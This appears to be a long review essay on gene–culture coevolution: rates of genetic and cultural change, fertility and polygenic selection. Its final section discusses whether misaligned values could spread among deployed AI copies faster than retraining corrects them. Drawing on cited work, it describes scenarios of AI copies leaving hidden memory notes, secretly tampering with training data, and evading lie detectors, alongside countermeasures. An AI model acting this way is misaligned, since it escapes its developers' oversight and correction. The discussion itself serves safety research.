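The test detects steady trends, so it easily misses alleles like these, and there may be many more of them. If hundreds of variants had been under constant selection for tens of thousands of years, populations on different continents would now differ completely at many places in the genome, but such complete differences are very rare. Akbari and colleagues conclude that selection pressures must have changed over time, and perhaps also intensified in the last 10,000 years.

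They checked this by comparing the age of each favoured mutation with the time it would have needed to reach its present frequency under constant selection. About a third of the favoured alleles are the original human versions, and another third are mutations roughly ten times older than constant selection would imply. At most a third fit the textbook case of a new mutation that has been spreading ever since it arose. Populations usually already carried a useful allele when conditions changed, so the long wait for a mutation emphasised in discussions of lactase was probably the exception.

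### What modern traits can say about the past

Most traits depend on thousands of variants, each with an effect too small for the scan to detect. A polygenic score adds up a person's variants, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with the trait in living people. Akbari and colleagues asked whether the average score for each of 563 traits had changed more over 10,000 years than ancestry and chance would explain, and 44 traits passed all three of their tests.

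The score for light skin rose by 1.8 standard deviations, and the score for body fat fell by about 1. Scores linked to schizophrenia fell by 0.74, while those linked to performance on intelligence tests rose by the same amount. The score for household income rose by 1.12. Each score captures only part of the variation in a trait, so these changes don't mean that people became thinner or cleverer by the same number of standard deviations.

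Selection can't have acted on household income in a village without money, so the variants in the income score must have affected something else that mattered then. The data do not show what that was. Variants associated with lower body fat today overlap heavily with those associated with more schooling, so selection on metabolism alone could have changed both scores. The team split the schooling score into a part related to thinking skills and a part related to other things, such as persistence, and found no significant difference between them. Brain volume showed no trend.

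Such scores have also misled people before. Without a correction for ancestry, the scan appears to show overwhelming selection on height, but the signal disappears with the correction. The schooling result is more reliable because it also appeared when the team used weights from East Asian studies, where the same ancestry patterns could not have caused it. A weaker version appeared with weights from comparisons within families. The trend in the variants is therefore probably real, but it is unclear what it means.

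### Slow genes or few pressures?

Genes seem to have responded quickly to strong selection from cultural change in only a few cases. The sickle-cell allele could have become common within 2,000 years of severe malaria arriving. The allele linked to multiple sclerosis had a selection coefficient of about 11 per cent in northern Europe for a time, or more than 5 per cent per copy, which is higher than most estimates for lactase persistence. In both cases the pressure was probably an infection that killed people before they could have children.

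The genome scan shows that selection was also acting at hundreds of places in the genome, and probably thousands, though far fewer causes, such as infection, diet and weak sunlight, may explain them. Selection at a typical site was slow, even with the useful allele already present.

Yet genes seem to have been capable of changing faster. A change of one standard deviation in 10,000 years is about 0.003 standard deviations per generation, while Pagel and colleagues estimated that most species can sustain 0.02 to 0.04. The two scales are not quite the same, but that difference is unlikely to account for a tenfold gap. The response was limited mostly because the selection pressures were weak or did not last. Some reversed when diseases changed, and others faded because people found their own remedy, as Mongolian herders did by fermenting milk.

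## Measured rates of cultural and genetic change

Writers on gene–culture coevolution usually assume that culture changes faster than genes, but few have measured both on the same scale. Pagel and colleagues gave their limits for genetic change in standard deviations per generation. That unit doesn't suit archaeology, because archaeologists often report an artefact's average size without saying how much specimens vary, and it is unclear how long a generation is for artefacts such as arrowheads.

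### Arrowheads, pots and animals

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, used a unit called the darwin instead:

rate in darwins = ln(*x*₂/*x*₁)/*t*

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average sizes of the thing measured at the start and the end, and *t* is the time between them in millions of years. If the average spearhead in a region lengthens from 50 to 55 millimetres in a century, the rate is the natural logarithm of 1.1 (0.095) divided by 0.0001 million years, or about 950 darwins. Because the formula uses ratios, teeth and houses that double in size over the same period have the same rate.

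Perreault compared 573 rates of change in artefacts from archaeological studies with 503 rates for wild and fossil animals. The artefacts, mostly North American, included stone points, cooking pots, clay pipe stems and longhouses, and each rate was for change in a single measurement, such as length or thickness. The artefacts changed at an average of 4,709 darwins and the animals at 3,187.

These averages mean little by themselves, because a measured rate depends on the interval between measurements. Suppose the walls of a village's pots get 2 per cent thicker or thinner from one year to the next, with no lasting trend. Over one year, that is a rate of about 20,000 darwins. If the walls are still only 2 per cent from their original thickness after 1,000 years, the rate over that period is about 20 darwins. Short intervals capture fluctuations that cancel out over longer ones. Most traits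 also have practical limits, so the total change stops growing as the interval gets longer.

To correct for this, Perreault plotted rate against interval on logarithmic scales, fitted a line to each group, and compared the lines at equal intervals. (The 20-year row below follows from the slopes he reports.)

| Interval | Artefacts, darwins | Animals, darwins | Typical change in artefacts | Typical change in animals |
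|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21,989 | 14,707 | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 20 years | about 3,600 | about 1,350 | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 years | 348.5 | 60.85 | 42% | 6% |

Over one year, artefacts change only about one and a half times as fast as animals, but over 1,000 years they change nearly six times as fast. Recent finds tend to lie closer together in time than ancient ones, so the interval effect would make recent technology seem to change faster even if the underlying pace had stayed the same.

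Some of the widening gap may come from plasticity, the ability of an animal's body to respond to its surroundings without genetic change, as when better food produces larger young. Perreault warns that some of the animal rates measured over short intervals may reflect plasticity, with genetic change dominating only over longer intervals. If so, genes change even more slowly over a few years than the table suggests.

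Perreault's sample probably misses the fastest cultural changes too. When a region's pottery changes abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the locals adopted a new style or new people moved in, and he used only cases that looked continuous.

Most of the fast animal rates come from species that live for months. When Perreault recalculated change per generation, counting 20 years as one generation for artefacts, the gap between artefacts and animals grew to roughly 35- or 40-fold, based on his coefficients. That figure is rough because some standard errors in the published table don't match their significance levels. Much of the increase also comes from the conversion, which compares 20 years of change in pots with a much shorter period in a small animal. But the per-generation comparison is the relevant one for humans because we breed slowly.

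### Pop songs and finches

In 2020 Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues published an apparently opposite result for modern culture. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they tracked scores of traits in 17,094 American hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 British Medical Journal articles. The traits included loud guitars, engine power and how often novels dealt with grief. Over periods of about 50 or 60 years, these products changed at roughly the same speed as two kinds of moth, a snail and Darwin's finches.

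These animals evolve unusually fast. Biologists had followed them for decades in the hope of watching evolution happen, and the team thought their rates were near the upper limit for organic change. They also breed about once a year. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objects that the useful question is how fast a moth would evolve if it lived as long as a person. Leroi replies that a song's generation, the time it takes to inspire another song, is also about a year. But he agrees that even the slowest of the cultural products he studied changed faster than human biology, so the two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest.

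Lambert's team also found that culture fluctuates a great deal with little net change. Leroi's example is guitar rock, which goes out of fashion, sounds fresh again after a few years and returns to the charts. He suspects that people like moderate novelty, which keeps producers close to what already sells.

Cultural turnover can speed up over time. Schneider and Gros (2019), in *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, found that the number of albums reaching the top rose from about a dozen a year to about 40 over three decades. Most number-one albums used to take more than a month to reach the top, whereas albums now enter there or never reach it. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports a similar trend in the board game Go, where players switch between two families of opening moves at ever shorter intervals. The yearly changes peaked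 just after the computer program AlphaGo's victory and have since become smaller.

Lambert's team had no suitable data on computers or mobile phones, and Leroi expects that these would have changed much faster than any animal.

None of these studies measured values. Rates in darwins can only be calculated for things with a measurable size, which a code of honour doesn't have. Perreault says it is unclear how far his results extend to norms, institutions or political structures. The southern students' code of honour suggests that people may well change their tools faster than their morals.

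### The fall in birth rates

Family size is closer to a value because it reflects what people want from life, though contraception, income and child survival also affect it. Governments have long counted births, and the usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at current birth rates. In Thailand it fell from more than six in the early 1960s to fewer than two in the early 1990s, according to Prospect's *Too few people?*. That is more than 36,000 darwins over 30 years, at least ten times the typical rate for Perreault's artefacts over the same interval. Thailand was an extreme case, but it shows that a norm can change much faster than artefacts typically do.

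Natural selection should push the other way, towards larger families. The *breeder's equation* gives the expected response:

*R* = *h*²*S*

*R* is the change in a trait's average over one generation, and *h*² is the trait's heritability. *S*, the selection differential, is the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus its average in the whole population.

If four women have 0, 2, 2 and 4 children, they average two each. Of their eight children, four have a mother with two children and four have a mother with four. The average child's mother therefore has three children, one more than the average woman, so *S* is one child. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for counts of chance events. *S* is then exactly one child,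 whatever the average. At the heritability they use, 0.3, the next generation would have 0.3 more children per woman.

At that rate, a population with 1.5 births per woman would need two generations, or about 60 years, to return to 2.1, roughly the replacement level. Thai fertility fell by four births per woman in one generation, and making up a fall of that size would take 13 generations, or about 400 years.

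The heritability is the weakest number in this calculation. Collins and Page use 0.3, the middle of a range from 0.2 to 0.4. The highest value comes from the geneticist R. A. Fisher, who found in 1930 that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each additional child her mother had had, and 0.11 more for each additional child her grandmother had had. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* prefers an estimate of about 0.15, from a study of the intervals between births, which would halve the response. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* reports estimates that vary considerably from decade to decade and tend to be higher when families are smaller. This fits the Danish twin studies, in which heritability rose as the large-family norm weakened. But the Icelandic estimates were made by doubling the correlation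 between relatives, so they count anything that families pass on by example as heredity.

### Forecasts of a recovery

In its population forecasts, the United Nations assumes that once fertility has fallen to a low level, it fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation, which adds 0.05 children per woman every five years. Their median forecast for the end of the century is 2.46 births per woman instead of 1.83 in Europe, and 2.67 instead of 1.85 in North America. They forecast a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, with less than a 5 per cent chance that the population stops growing this century.

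Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) point out in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that, under the same model, fertility in rich countries should already have risen over the previous half-century. By the arithmetic above, it should have risen by half a child per woman, but fertility didn't rise.

Fertility is falling even where it is high. In 46 of 48 mostly poorer countries, which together account for 60 per cent of the world's births, women born in the late 1980s had fewer children by the age of 30 than women born in the early 1950s. The number also fell in all 16 groups of Indian women defined by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but completed families shrank by about 20 per cent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and women born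 in the 1970s.

Arenberg and colleagues then ask what happens if one group does keep its high fertility. Suppose its women have 1.2 daughters each, while other women have 0.33. Four in five daughters from the first group keep their mother's habits, and a quarter of daughters from the second group adopt them. Although fertility now runs strongly in families, the population shrinks by 1.3 per cent a generation once the high-fertility group settles at about three-quarters of the total. But the population would grow if just 82 per cent of the first group's daughters kept their mother's habits, instead of 80.

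This argument works better for religion than for genes. A daughter who leaves a strict church may adopt the family size common outside it, but she keeps any alleles she inherited that made her mother want children, and can pass them on. Arenberg and colleagues acknowledge that fixed chances of staying or leaving do not match standard genetic inheritance, and they offer other versions of the model that still produce decline.

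Culture may keep changing, which is a more serious obstacle to a genetic recovery. Low fertility can spread like the costly habit in the earlier model, because people from larger families adopt it even though those who have it leave fewer children. Martin Kolk and colleagues showed in 2014 that selection eventually restores fertility if a small-family lifestyle appears once, but that a steady supply of new lifestyles can keep it low. Collins and Page accept this but suggest that people may be adapting to modern life in general, since the families that are growing have kept having children despite contraception, careers and city living. A new lifestyle would have to be of a different kind to lower their fertility. Such adaptation is possible, but a genetic gain of 0.3 children per generation is small compared with the cultural change that removed four in 30 years. In a reply on the economist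 Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, one of the two calls it a fair question whether fertility will get back above replacement at all.

### Selection in living populations

Genetic change is measurable within a lifetime. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated polygenic scores for schooling in Icelanders, using weights from studies of about 279,000 people elsewhere. The score explained 3.74 per cent of the variation in Icelanders' years of education. The team used the national genealogy to count the children of 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975. For each standard deviation increase in the score, women had 0.084 fewer children and men 0.054 fewer. Women with higher scores also had their first child later.

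Across 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990, the average score seemed to fall by 0.018 standard deviations per decade. This exaggerates the fall because people with high scores live longer, so the oldest participants had higher scores than their generation as a whole. Among people born from 1940 onwards, few of whom had died, the fall was 0.012. A separate calculation, based on how many children people had and when, gave 0.010, which Kong and colleagues take as their estimate. They think the full genetic component of schooling, most of which the score misses, could be falling two to three times as fast.

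This is about 13 times the average rate at which the related score for intelligence tests rose over the last 10,000 years. Akbari and colleagues note that the recent Icelandic trend is opposite to the long-term one. But Perreault's point about intervals also applies here, because a trend over 80 years will usually look faster than an average over 10,000 years, since any reversals partly cancel out in the longer average.

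The change is small in practice. Kong and colleagues cite figures of up to 40 per cent for the share of variation in schooling that genes account for. At 40 per cent, a fall two to three times as fast as the measured one would shorten the average Icelander's education by two or three weeks per decade. Actual schooling rose throughout. ZME Science quoted Kari Stefansson, who helped lead the study, as saying that "we control the environment in which these genetic factors play out".

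Britain shows a pattern similar to Iceland's. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, examined 33 polygenic scores in 409,629 British volunteers from UK Biobank. Several scores shifted by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation over 30 years of births, though emigration and differences in who volunteered could explain part of that. When the researchers weighted the volunteers to resemble the wider population, 23 of the 33 scores were clearly associated with family size. Scores that predict more education, higher earnings and better health mostly predicted fewer children.

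Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this with economics. A higher wage makes children easier to afford, but it also means parents lose more pay for time spent raising them. The second effect seems to dominate among poorer people and single parents, where selection was several times as strong. Among women who started their families later, selection reversed direction. The Icelandic result also depends on young parents, because the link between the score and family size disappeared when Kong and colleagues excluded the 18 per cent of children born to women aged 21 or younger. Selection against these variants could therefore weaken or reverse if early births became rare, even if the variants themselves did not change.

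In Estonia, the relationship between education and number of children has differed between the sexes. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) used the national population register for everyone born there between 1925 and 1977. Women with only primary education always had the most children, nearly one more than graduates among those born in 1959. Among men born since the 1950s, the least educated had the fewest children, and graduates came to have the most. Because sons and daughters inherit most of the same genes, opposite selection in the two sexes partly cancels out. The register contains no DNA data. It may also exaggerate the pattern in men, because unregistered fathers are probably more often poorly educated. But if the pattern is even roughly right, a study of Estonian mothers alone would give a misleading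 picture of the direction of genetic change.

### Has culture taken over?

Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine argued in *BioScience* in 2025 that humans are shifting from genetic to cultural inheritance as their main way of adapting. In their preprint *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, they apply the breeder's equation to both genes and culture, dividing the response to selection by the generation time. The generation time for genes is about the age at which people have children, while for culture it is the time between learning something and passing it on, which may be seconds. Learners can also choose whom to copy, which can raise the selection differential (*S*), and teachers can correct mistakes, which can raise heritability (*h*²).

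Waring and Wood divide the transition into three stages. In the first, genes evolve to support learning, and in their view this is the only stage that fits Wilson's image of genes holding culture on a leash. In the second, genes and culture reinforce each other, as in dairying. In the third, culture solves problems before genes can respond, which they call cultural preemption. "Cultural evolution eats genetic evolution for breakfast", Wood says in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*. Spectacles and caesarean sections are standard examples of preemption. A woman born by caesarean is more likely to need one when she gives birth, so the procedure also increases later dependence on hospitals. Waring and Wood estimate that humanity has recently entered the third stage and is far from completing it.

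The Mongolian herders who fermented their milk fit Waring and Wood's account better than family size does. Waring and Wood expect the genetic share of many traits to fall eventually towards zero, but in Denmark the heritability of family size rose when the culture changed. They also expect selection on individual reproduction to weaken in the long run, but in Britain it seems to have strengthened on eight of the 33 scores.

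Another limit of Waring and Wood's equation is that high values of *S* and *h*² make harmful techniques spread quickly, as well as useful ones. They warn against treating cultural evolution as progress.

In Overcoming Bias' *Humanity's Sports Car Has Broken Steering*, Hanson argues that people can quickly test a new way to fish or build a hut, but may need generations to find out whether a new norm about marriage or work serves them well. In the past, societies with bad norms did worse than their neighbours, and selection among many different cultures corrected the mistakes. Over the last few centuries, he says, that selection has become far weaker, cultures have become more alike, and norms have changed faster than ever. He calls the result drift. He doesn't claim that life is already bad, and he grants that technology is improving faster than before.

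Falling fertility is Hanson's strongest evidence, and the data from Arenberg and colleagues partly support him, since fertility is falling in groups with very different religions and incomes. But a norm that reduces the number of descendants isn't necessarily bad for the people who adopt it. A Thai woman with two children in 1990 may have been healthier, richer and freer than her mother with six. If low fertility lasts, societies will shrink and age. That could do real harm, depending on how low fertility goes and how people respond, but the speed of the fall doesn't show whether it will. Hanson also gives no measurements of how strong selection among cultures once was or how much cultural variety has disappeared.

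Hanson agrees with Waring and Wood that genes change too slowly to steer modern societies. But Waring and Wood predict that cultural groups will become more distinct and more tightly organised, whereas Hanson believes that cultural variety has already collapsed. Asking people in many countries the same questions about family, work and religion over several decades could show whether societies are growing apart or converging.

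## The argument that AI retraining is a slow outer optimizer

Hanson worries about norms that change faster than selection can act on them, and a similar worry appears in writing about AI. Copies of a model in use may pick up values from each other between retrainings, just as people pick up customs too quickly for genetic selection to act.

The full argument draws on several writers and has four steps:

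1. Training gives a model its initial values, which all its copies share. ("Values" here means only steady tendencies to favour some outcomes over others, whatever produces them.)
2. Copies in use exchange text. They read notes that earlier copies left in a memory bank, work on the same files and post messages where other copies will find them.
3. Some values make a copy more likely to write text that instils the same values in its readers. These values become more common, whether or not they are good ones.
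4. The developer corrects the model by retraining it, but only at intervals. By then the value may be too widespread or too well hidden to remove.

Step 4 treats retraining as an outer optimizer that is too slow to keep up with the learner it shaped. Most of the disagreement is about the last two steps, because the first two only describe AI agents that share notes.

### From sailors to memory banks

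The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested in 2020 that ideas might steer people the way sailors steer ships. Knowing whether a ship carries pirates or merchants is more useful for predicting where it will go than knowing the size of its hold. If advanced AI worked the same way, its goals could depend on ideas it came across after training, which its developer could not predict. Kokotajlo called the implications vague, and he did not explain how one copy of a model would pass an idea to another.

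In 2022 he coached a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme whose participants were mostly new to the field. Farlow, Rush and Ceruti began with a standard distinction between the base objective, for which a developer trains a model, and the mesa-objective, which the trained model pursues. In the usual human example, genes for sexual desire spread because sex led to children, but people now have sex with contraception. The team proposed a third, "memetic" objective, the spread of ideas for their own sake. Their main example was religion, which people learn from both parents and friends and which may raise or lower the number of children they have. They said much less about AI, noting that models reproduce prejudices in their training text. But models learn those values during training, and the argument depends on values that spread afterwards.

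Alex Mallen gave the most detailed version of this argument in 2025, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*. Mallen imagines an AI that sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually responds harmlessly, but occasionally it writes a prominent note in a memory bank that humans cannot read, urging later copies to care more about AI welfare. Over a long deployment, such notes could give the copies a lasting aim, strong enough that they secretly tamper with the next model's training data.

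Mallen also gives a reason to expect step 3. A value about the distant future gives a copy a reason to influence other copies, because later copies can help bring that future about, whereas a value about only the present task does not. Long-term values should therefore spread more readily, and many dangerous values are long-term.

Tests before release could easily miss this because the value may still be rare or absent. Testers can fill a memory bank with invented notes, but they can't easily reproduce the long history in which copies keep some notes and drop others. In 2025, Mallen called the risk speculative, noting that there was no clear example and that it was uncertain whether such values would spread through memory banks, shared files or frequent small updates to the model. By 2026, Mallen expected culture to account for much of what motivates AI systems once they could work coherently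 for long enough.

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, are more concerned with step 4. In their scenario, an agent's values shift as its memory grows. Developers notice the change with lie detectors and retrain the agent until the alarms stop. The shifted values come back, so the developers retrain again. Each round removes only the agents that set off an alarm, until the detectors miss most of the remaining misalignment.

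### How thorough a correction has to be

The following model is an illustration, and the growth rates in it are guesses, not measurements. Suppose a few copies among a million hold an unwanted value, and their number grows at a rate *r* per day while the value is rare. After *T* days there are e^(*rT*) times as many. The developer then corrects all the copies, which removes the value from a fraction *c* of those that hold it. Over the whole cycle, the number of holders changes by a factor of (1 − *c*)e^(*rT*), so it shrinks only if

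*c* > 1 − e^(−*rT*).

This is the formula for a costly habit in another form, with retraining in place of the children that people with the habit fail to have. Each correction has to remove the value from more than the following share of its holders:

| Time between corrections | Value doubles every 2 days | Value doubles every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 7% | 1.4% |
| 1 day | 29% | 7% |
| 7 days | 91% | 38% |
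| 30 days | 99.997% | 87.5% |

Each extra doubling between corrections halves the share of holders that the developer can miss without the number of holders growing from one correction to the next. With 15 doublings in a month, that share is one in 32,768.

A correction can therefore remove a value from almost every copy and still fail to stop its spread. Suppose ten copies in a million hold the value at first, and their number doubles every two days, slowing only as fewer copies remain to convert. After 30 days, about 247,000 copies hold it. If the developer then removes it from 99.9 per cent of them, 247 are left, about 25 times as many as a month earlier. By the end of the second month, 890,000 copies hold it. If equally effective corrections were made weekly, the ten holders would grow to only about 113 before the first correction, which should leave none.

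Only the product *rT* matters. Copies of a model can exchange text much faster than villagers can exchange customs, so *r* could be very high. But a developer can shorten *T*, the correction interval, whereas natural selection can't act on the next generation before it is born. *T* also includes the time a developer takes to notice a problem, so frequent updates don't help if nobody knows what to correct.

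Retraining can also make copies less receptive to a value, which lowers *r*. If they became a tenth as likely to adopt it, a two-day doubling time would become 20 days, and a monthly correction would have to remove the value from only 65 per cent of the copies that held it. In the earlier genetic model, an allele that lowered its bearers' chance of adopting a habit by 10 percentage points needed well over a hundred generations to become common, whereas a developer can give such a change to every copy at once. If the change lowered *r* to zero, the value would stop spreading even if the developer didn't remove it from any copies.

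### Notes that survive a reset

The argument so far assumes that correcting a copy of an AI model removes a value from that copy. But a value that spreads through text may be stored outside the AI model, in which case replacing the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) leaves the text unchanged. Similarly, people with new genes would still grow up among their parents' books.

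Suppose a developer resets every copy with new weights and clears 99 per cent of the places where the notes are stored. If the new copies respond to the notes as before, and the value becomes twice as common every two days, it will return to its earlier level in about 13 days. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete the remaining notes too, or train the model to ignore them.

Mallen suggests that a developer could delete memories regularly, keep several memory banks that do not share their contents, or run some copies of the AI with no long-term memory. Those copies could also monitor the others, because notes they never read can't influence them. But long-term memory is useful, and a monitor without it may not know enough about a long project to recognise a bad action.

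Some text is also outside the developer's control. A company can delete its own memory bank, but it can't simply delete a customer's code or a public web page. Public text could end up in the next model's training data, and a value that spread during use would then become one of the initial values in step 1.

### What imperfect tests leave behind

The formula also assumes that every instance of a value is equally easy to find. Suppose an obvious version doubles every two days and each monthly correction removes 99.999 per cent of it, while a subtle version doubles every four days but each correction removes only half of it. The obvious version shrinks to a third of its previous size each month, while the subtle one grows 90-fold. Daily corrections would shrink the subtle version too, because it could not grow enough in a day to replace the half it lost. But this works only if each correction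 removes half of what is left. More frequent testing would not remove a kind of value that the developer's test always misses.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines what such tests do to a population of models over many generations. In the simulation, a model is a collection of beliefs. Each belief has a score on the developer's test and a true value, which is positive if the belief does good and negative if it does harm. A belief counts as deceptive if it scores well and does harm, whether or not anything intends to deceive. Models with higher scores leave more descendants.

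In the simplest version, Eicher varied how closely scores tracked true value, with 50 runs at each setting. When scores matched true value perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained. When scores carried no information about value, deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25 per cent to an average of 34.7 per cent.

A later version used three groups of beliefs: good ones with high scores, harmful ones with equally high scores, and roughly neutral ones with low scores. When the harmful group supplied 10 per cent of beliefs at the start, 31.8 per cent were deceptive at the end, and when it supplied 50 per cent, 55.3 per cent were. The test eliminates neutral beliefs but doesn't separate good ones from harmful ones, so both can take over the space. The neutral group's average value is barely above zero, so some of its beliefs do harm and still score above zero, which makes them deceptive too. The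 true starting share in the first case was therefore probably higher than 10 per cent, and the rise smaller than it looks.

In the simplest version, selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the final share of deceptive beliefs. Eicher attributes most of the change in the versions without mutation to chance and starting conditions. Under the strongest selection, letting beliefs mutate raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. With mutation, the models' true value was slightly worse under the strongest selection than under the weakest.

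Eicher then tried some remedies. Making the test better at detecting true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but average scores also fell. Updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points and raised true value without a measurable loss of score. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so two of the three might have been enough.

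The simulation supports the claim that imperfect testing can leave harmful values in place. It provides no evidence that such values spread between running copies, because its models inherit beliefs only from a parent model. It also assumes that beliefs act independently and that all evaluators are alike.

A toy model by Clymer and colleagues gives a more reassuring result. They simulated 10,000 agents, each with its own chance of becoming misaligned at each step. The developer removed detectable misaligned agents and replaced them with aligned agents whose traits came from the current population. Alignment declined only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it fell about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Agents that drifted quickly were usually caught early, leaving a population that drifted slowly. But when few agents were slow drifters at the start,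 undetectable misalignment had more time to build up.

Clymer and colleagues' second toy model, which has only four adjustable numbers, represents retraining more directly. Whenever a detector flags misalignment, retraining makes the AI more aligned but also makes the detector a little less reliable. They compare this to hammering a nail into a box on a slippery floor, where each blow drives the nail in but also pushes the box away. In the toy model, alignment held up when fooling the detector reduced the AI's performance. Whether fooling a detector would reduce a real AI's performance is unknown.

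Clymer and colleagues also trained two real models on ordinary instructions that neither rewarded nor punished good values. One hardly changed. The other became more misaligned and then less so, which the drift hypothesis does not predict. They call these results inconclusive, but overall they guess that the hypothesis will prove either wrong or harmless in practice. They point out that many people keep roughly the same values for a decade, and that developers can use AI agents to look for drift.

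### What a developer can do that natural selection cannot

A developer can foresee a problem and prevent it, whereas natural selection acts on a harmful habit only after the people who have it have left fewer descendants. For example, a developer who reads a paper about values spreading through memory banks can build the memory differently before anything goes wrong. Mallen suggests asking the model, while it is still well behaved, to write misleading memories for use in tests. Foresight is a large advantage, but it works only for problems that somebody has thought of.

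A developer can also read what is spreading, whereas genetic selection responds to a custom only through its effect on the number of children people raise. If agents keep their notes in plain text, a developer can search them, count how often copies refer to each one, and look for notes that change how copies behave. But memory stored as lists of numbers may work better than text and be much harder to read. Harmless-looking text can also carry a hidden meaning, and a copy that has adopted a value from its notes may not report those notes when asked to check for problems.

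A developer can also simultaneously change every copy of a model that it runs, whereas a favoured allele usually takes thousands of years to become common. If the result is bad, the developer can replace those copies with an earlier version, but natural selection can't restore an earlier generation. The developer can't do this for copies of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on other people's computers.

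Finally, a developer can train the next model on what copies learned in use. Genes can't record what a herder discovers about milk, so each generation has to learn it again from other people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, estimate how much this matters. In their model, the best behaviour suddenly changes, and one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new way. They count the generations a population needs to eliminate 90 per cent of the resulting loss in growth:

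- With natural selection alone, it takes 125 generations on average.
- If individuals also learn to close a tenth of the gap in each generation, and their offspring inherit the improvement, it takes 11.
- If individuals also try out variants of themselves and keep the best, it takes between 2 and 3.4, depending on how many they try.

If anything, the comparison overstates how fast natural selection works. Those who already have the new behaviour increase in number about 8 per cent faster per generation than the rest, well above most estimates of the advantage of lactase persistence.

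Fast retraining does not help if the developer optimizes for the wrong target. When the evaluator in Lo and Zhao's model had a mistaken target, the searching individuals reached the wrong behaviour just as quickly, and trying more variants got them there sooner. Their scores kept improving as this happened. Natural selection eventually corrected the population because it acts on actual growth rather than anyone's assessment of it, but the correction could be extremely slow when the mistake was small. A developer whose tests measure the wrong thing needs an independent check on how copies behave in use, since retraining against the same tests would repeat the mistake.

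These differences weaken the claim that retraining must come too late. Genetic selection lags behind cultural change because of how inheritance works, and nobody can shorten that lag much by paying attention. A developer's lag depends largely on how often it checks its models, what problems it can detect and whether it chooses to act.

### Did evolution fail?

Arguments from human evolution often assume that natural selection failed to make people want what it had selected for. Jacob Cannell rejects this in his 2023 essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He argues that humans are an enormous success by any reasonable measure of gene copies, more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. If intelligent species usually lost interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier ones that died out, and we don't.

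Commenters replied that natural selection favours alleles that become more common relative to others in the same population, rather than larger numbers as such. An allele that gives its carriers slightly more children than their neighbours will spread even if it makes everyone, carriers included, have fewer children than before and the species then dies out. By this standard, people who could raise six children and choose to have one are not doing what selection favoured. Cannell answered that species replicate too, so an allele that spread too well at its species' expense could fail in the long run, and that this creates selection for defences against such alleles.

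The exchange matters less for AI than either side suggests, because a developer wants copies that behave in certain ways, not more copies or a larger share of copies for their own sake. Humans could be very successful by Cannell's measure even after their values had changed completely. But the essay does correct a bias in the argument, because rapid cultural change doesn't necessarily work against whatever shaped the learner. Culture spread for thousands of years with little genetic supervision, and human numbers grew for most of that time.

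One commenter expected selection to correct low fertility eventually, as people who wanted more children left more descendants. Another replied that culture may change direction faster than even a quick genetic response. Collins and Page disagree with their critics on the same point, and falling birth rates haven't settled it.

Quintin Pope made a different objection in 2023. Natural selection adjusted genes, but the brain did most of its learning within a single lifetime, and nearly all of that learning was lost at death until people could pass it on. Culture then produced a sudden leap in human abilities by preserving learning that would otherwise have been lost. Pope argued that AI training has no comparable loss to correct, because it directly adjusts the network that does the learning and keeps what the network learns. He concluded that the human leap is poor evidence about what AI will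 do.

Pope's objection is persuasive for a model that stops learning when training ends and forgets each task once it's finished. Long-term memory makes the model's situation partly like that of humans, because copies can then learn things outside the weights and pass them on. The objection still has some force, because a developer can train on those memories, which natural selection could never do.

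### Breeders and wild selection

The argument about retraining overlaps with a broader debate about whether AI systems evolve by natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that they do, because AI systems vary, some are more successful than others, and new ones inherit features from the successful ones. Selection in nature tends to produce selfish creatures, so he expected competition between companies and countries to produce selfish AI.

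In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but they reject the conclusion drawn from this. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet most breeds are gentle because breeders decide which dogs have puppies. They argue that AI development resembles domestication, since people decide which systems to build, release and abandon. Developers can also make large, deliberate changes, whereas natural selection mostly works with small accidental ones. Commercial competition can also favor safety, as it did when air travel became much safer because passengers wanted safe flights. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) similarly assumes that people will control AI reproduction, at least at first, by allocating computing resources.

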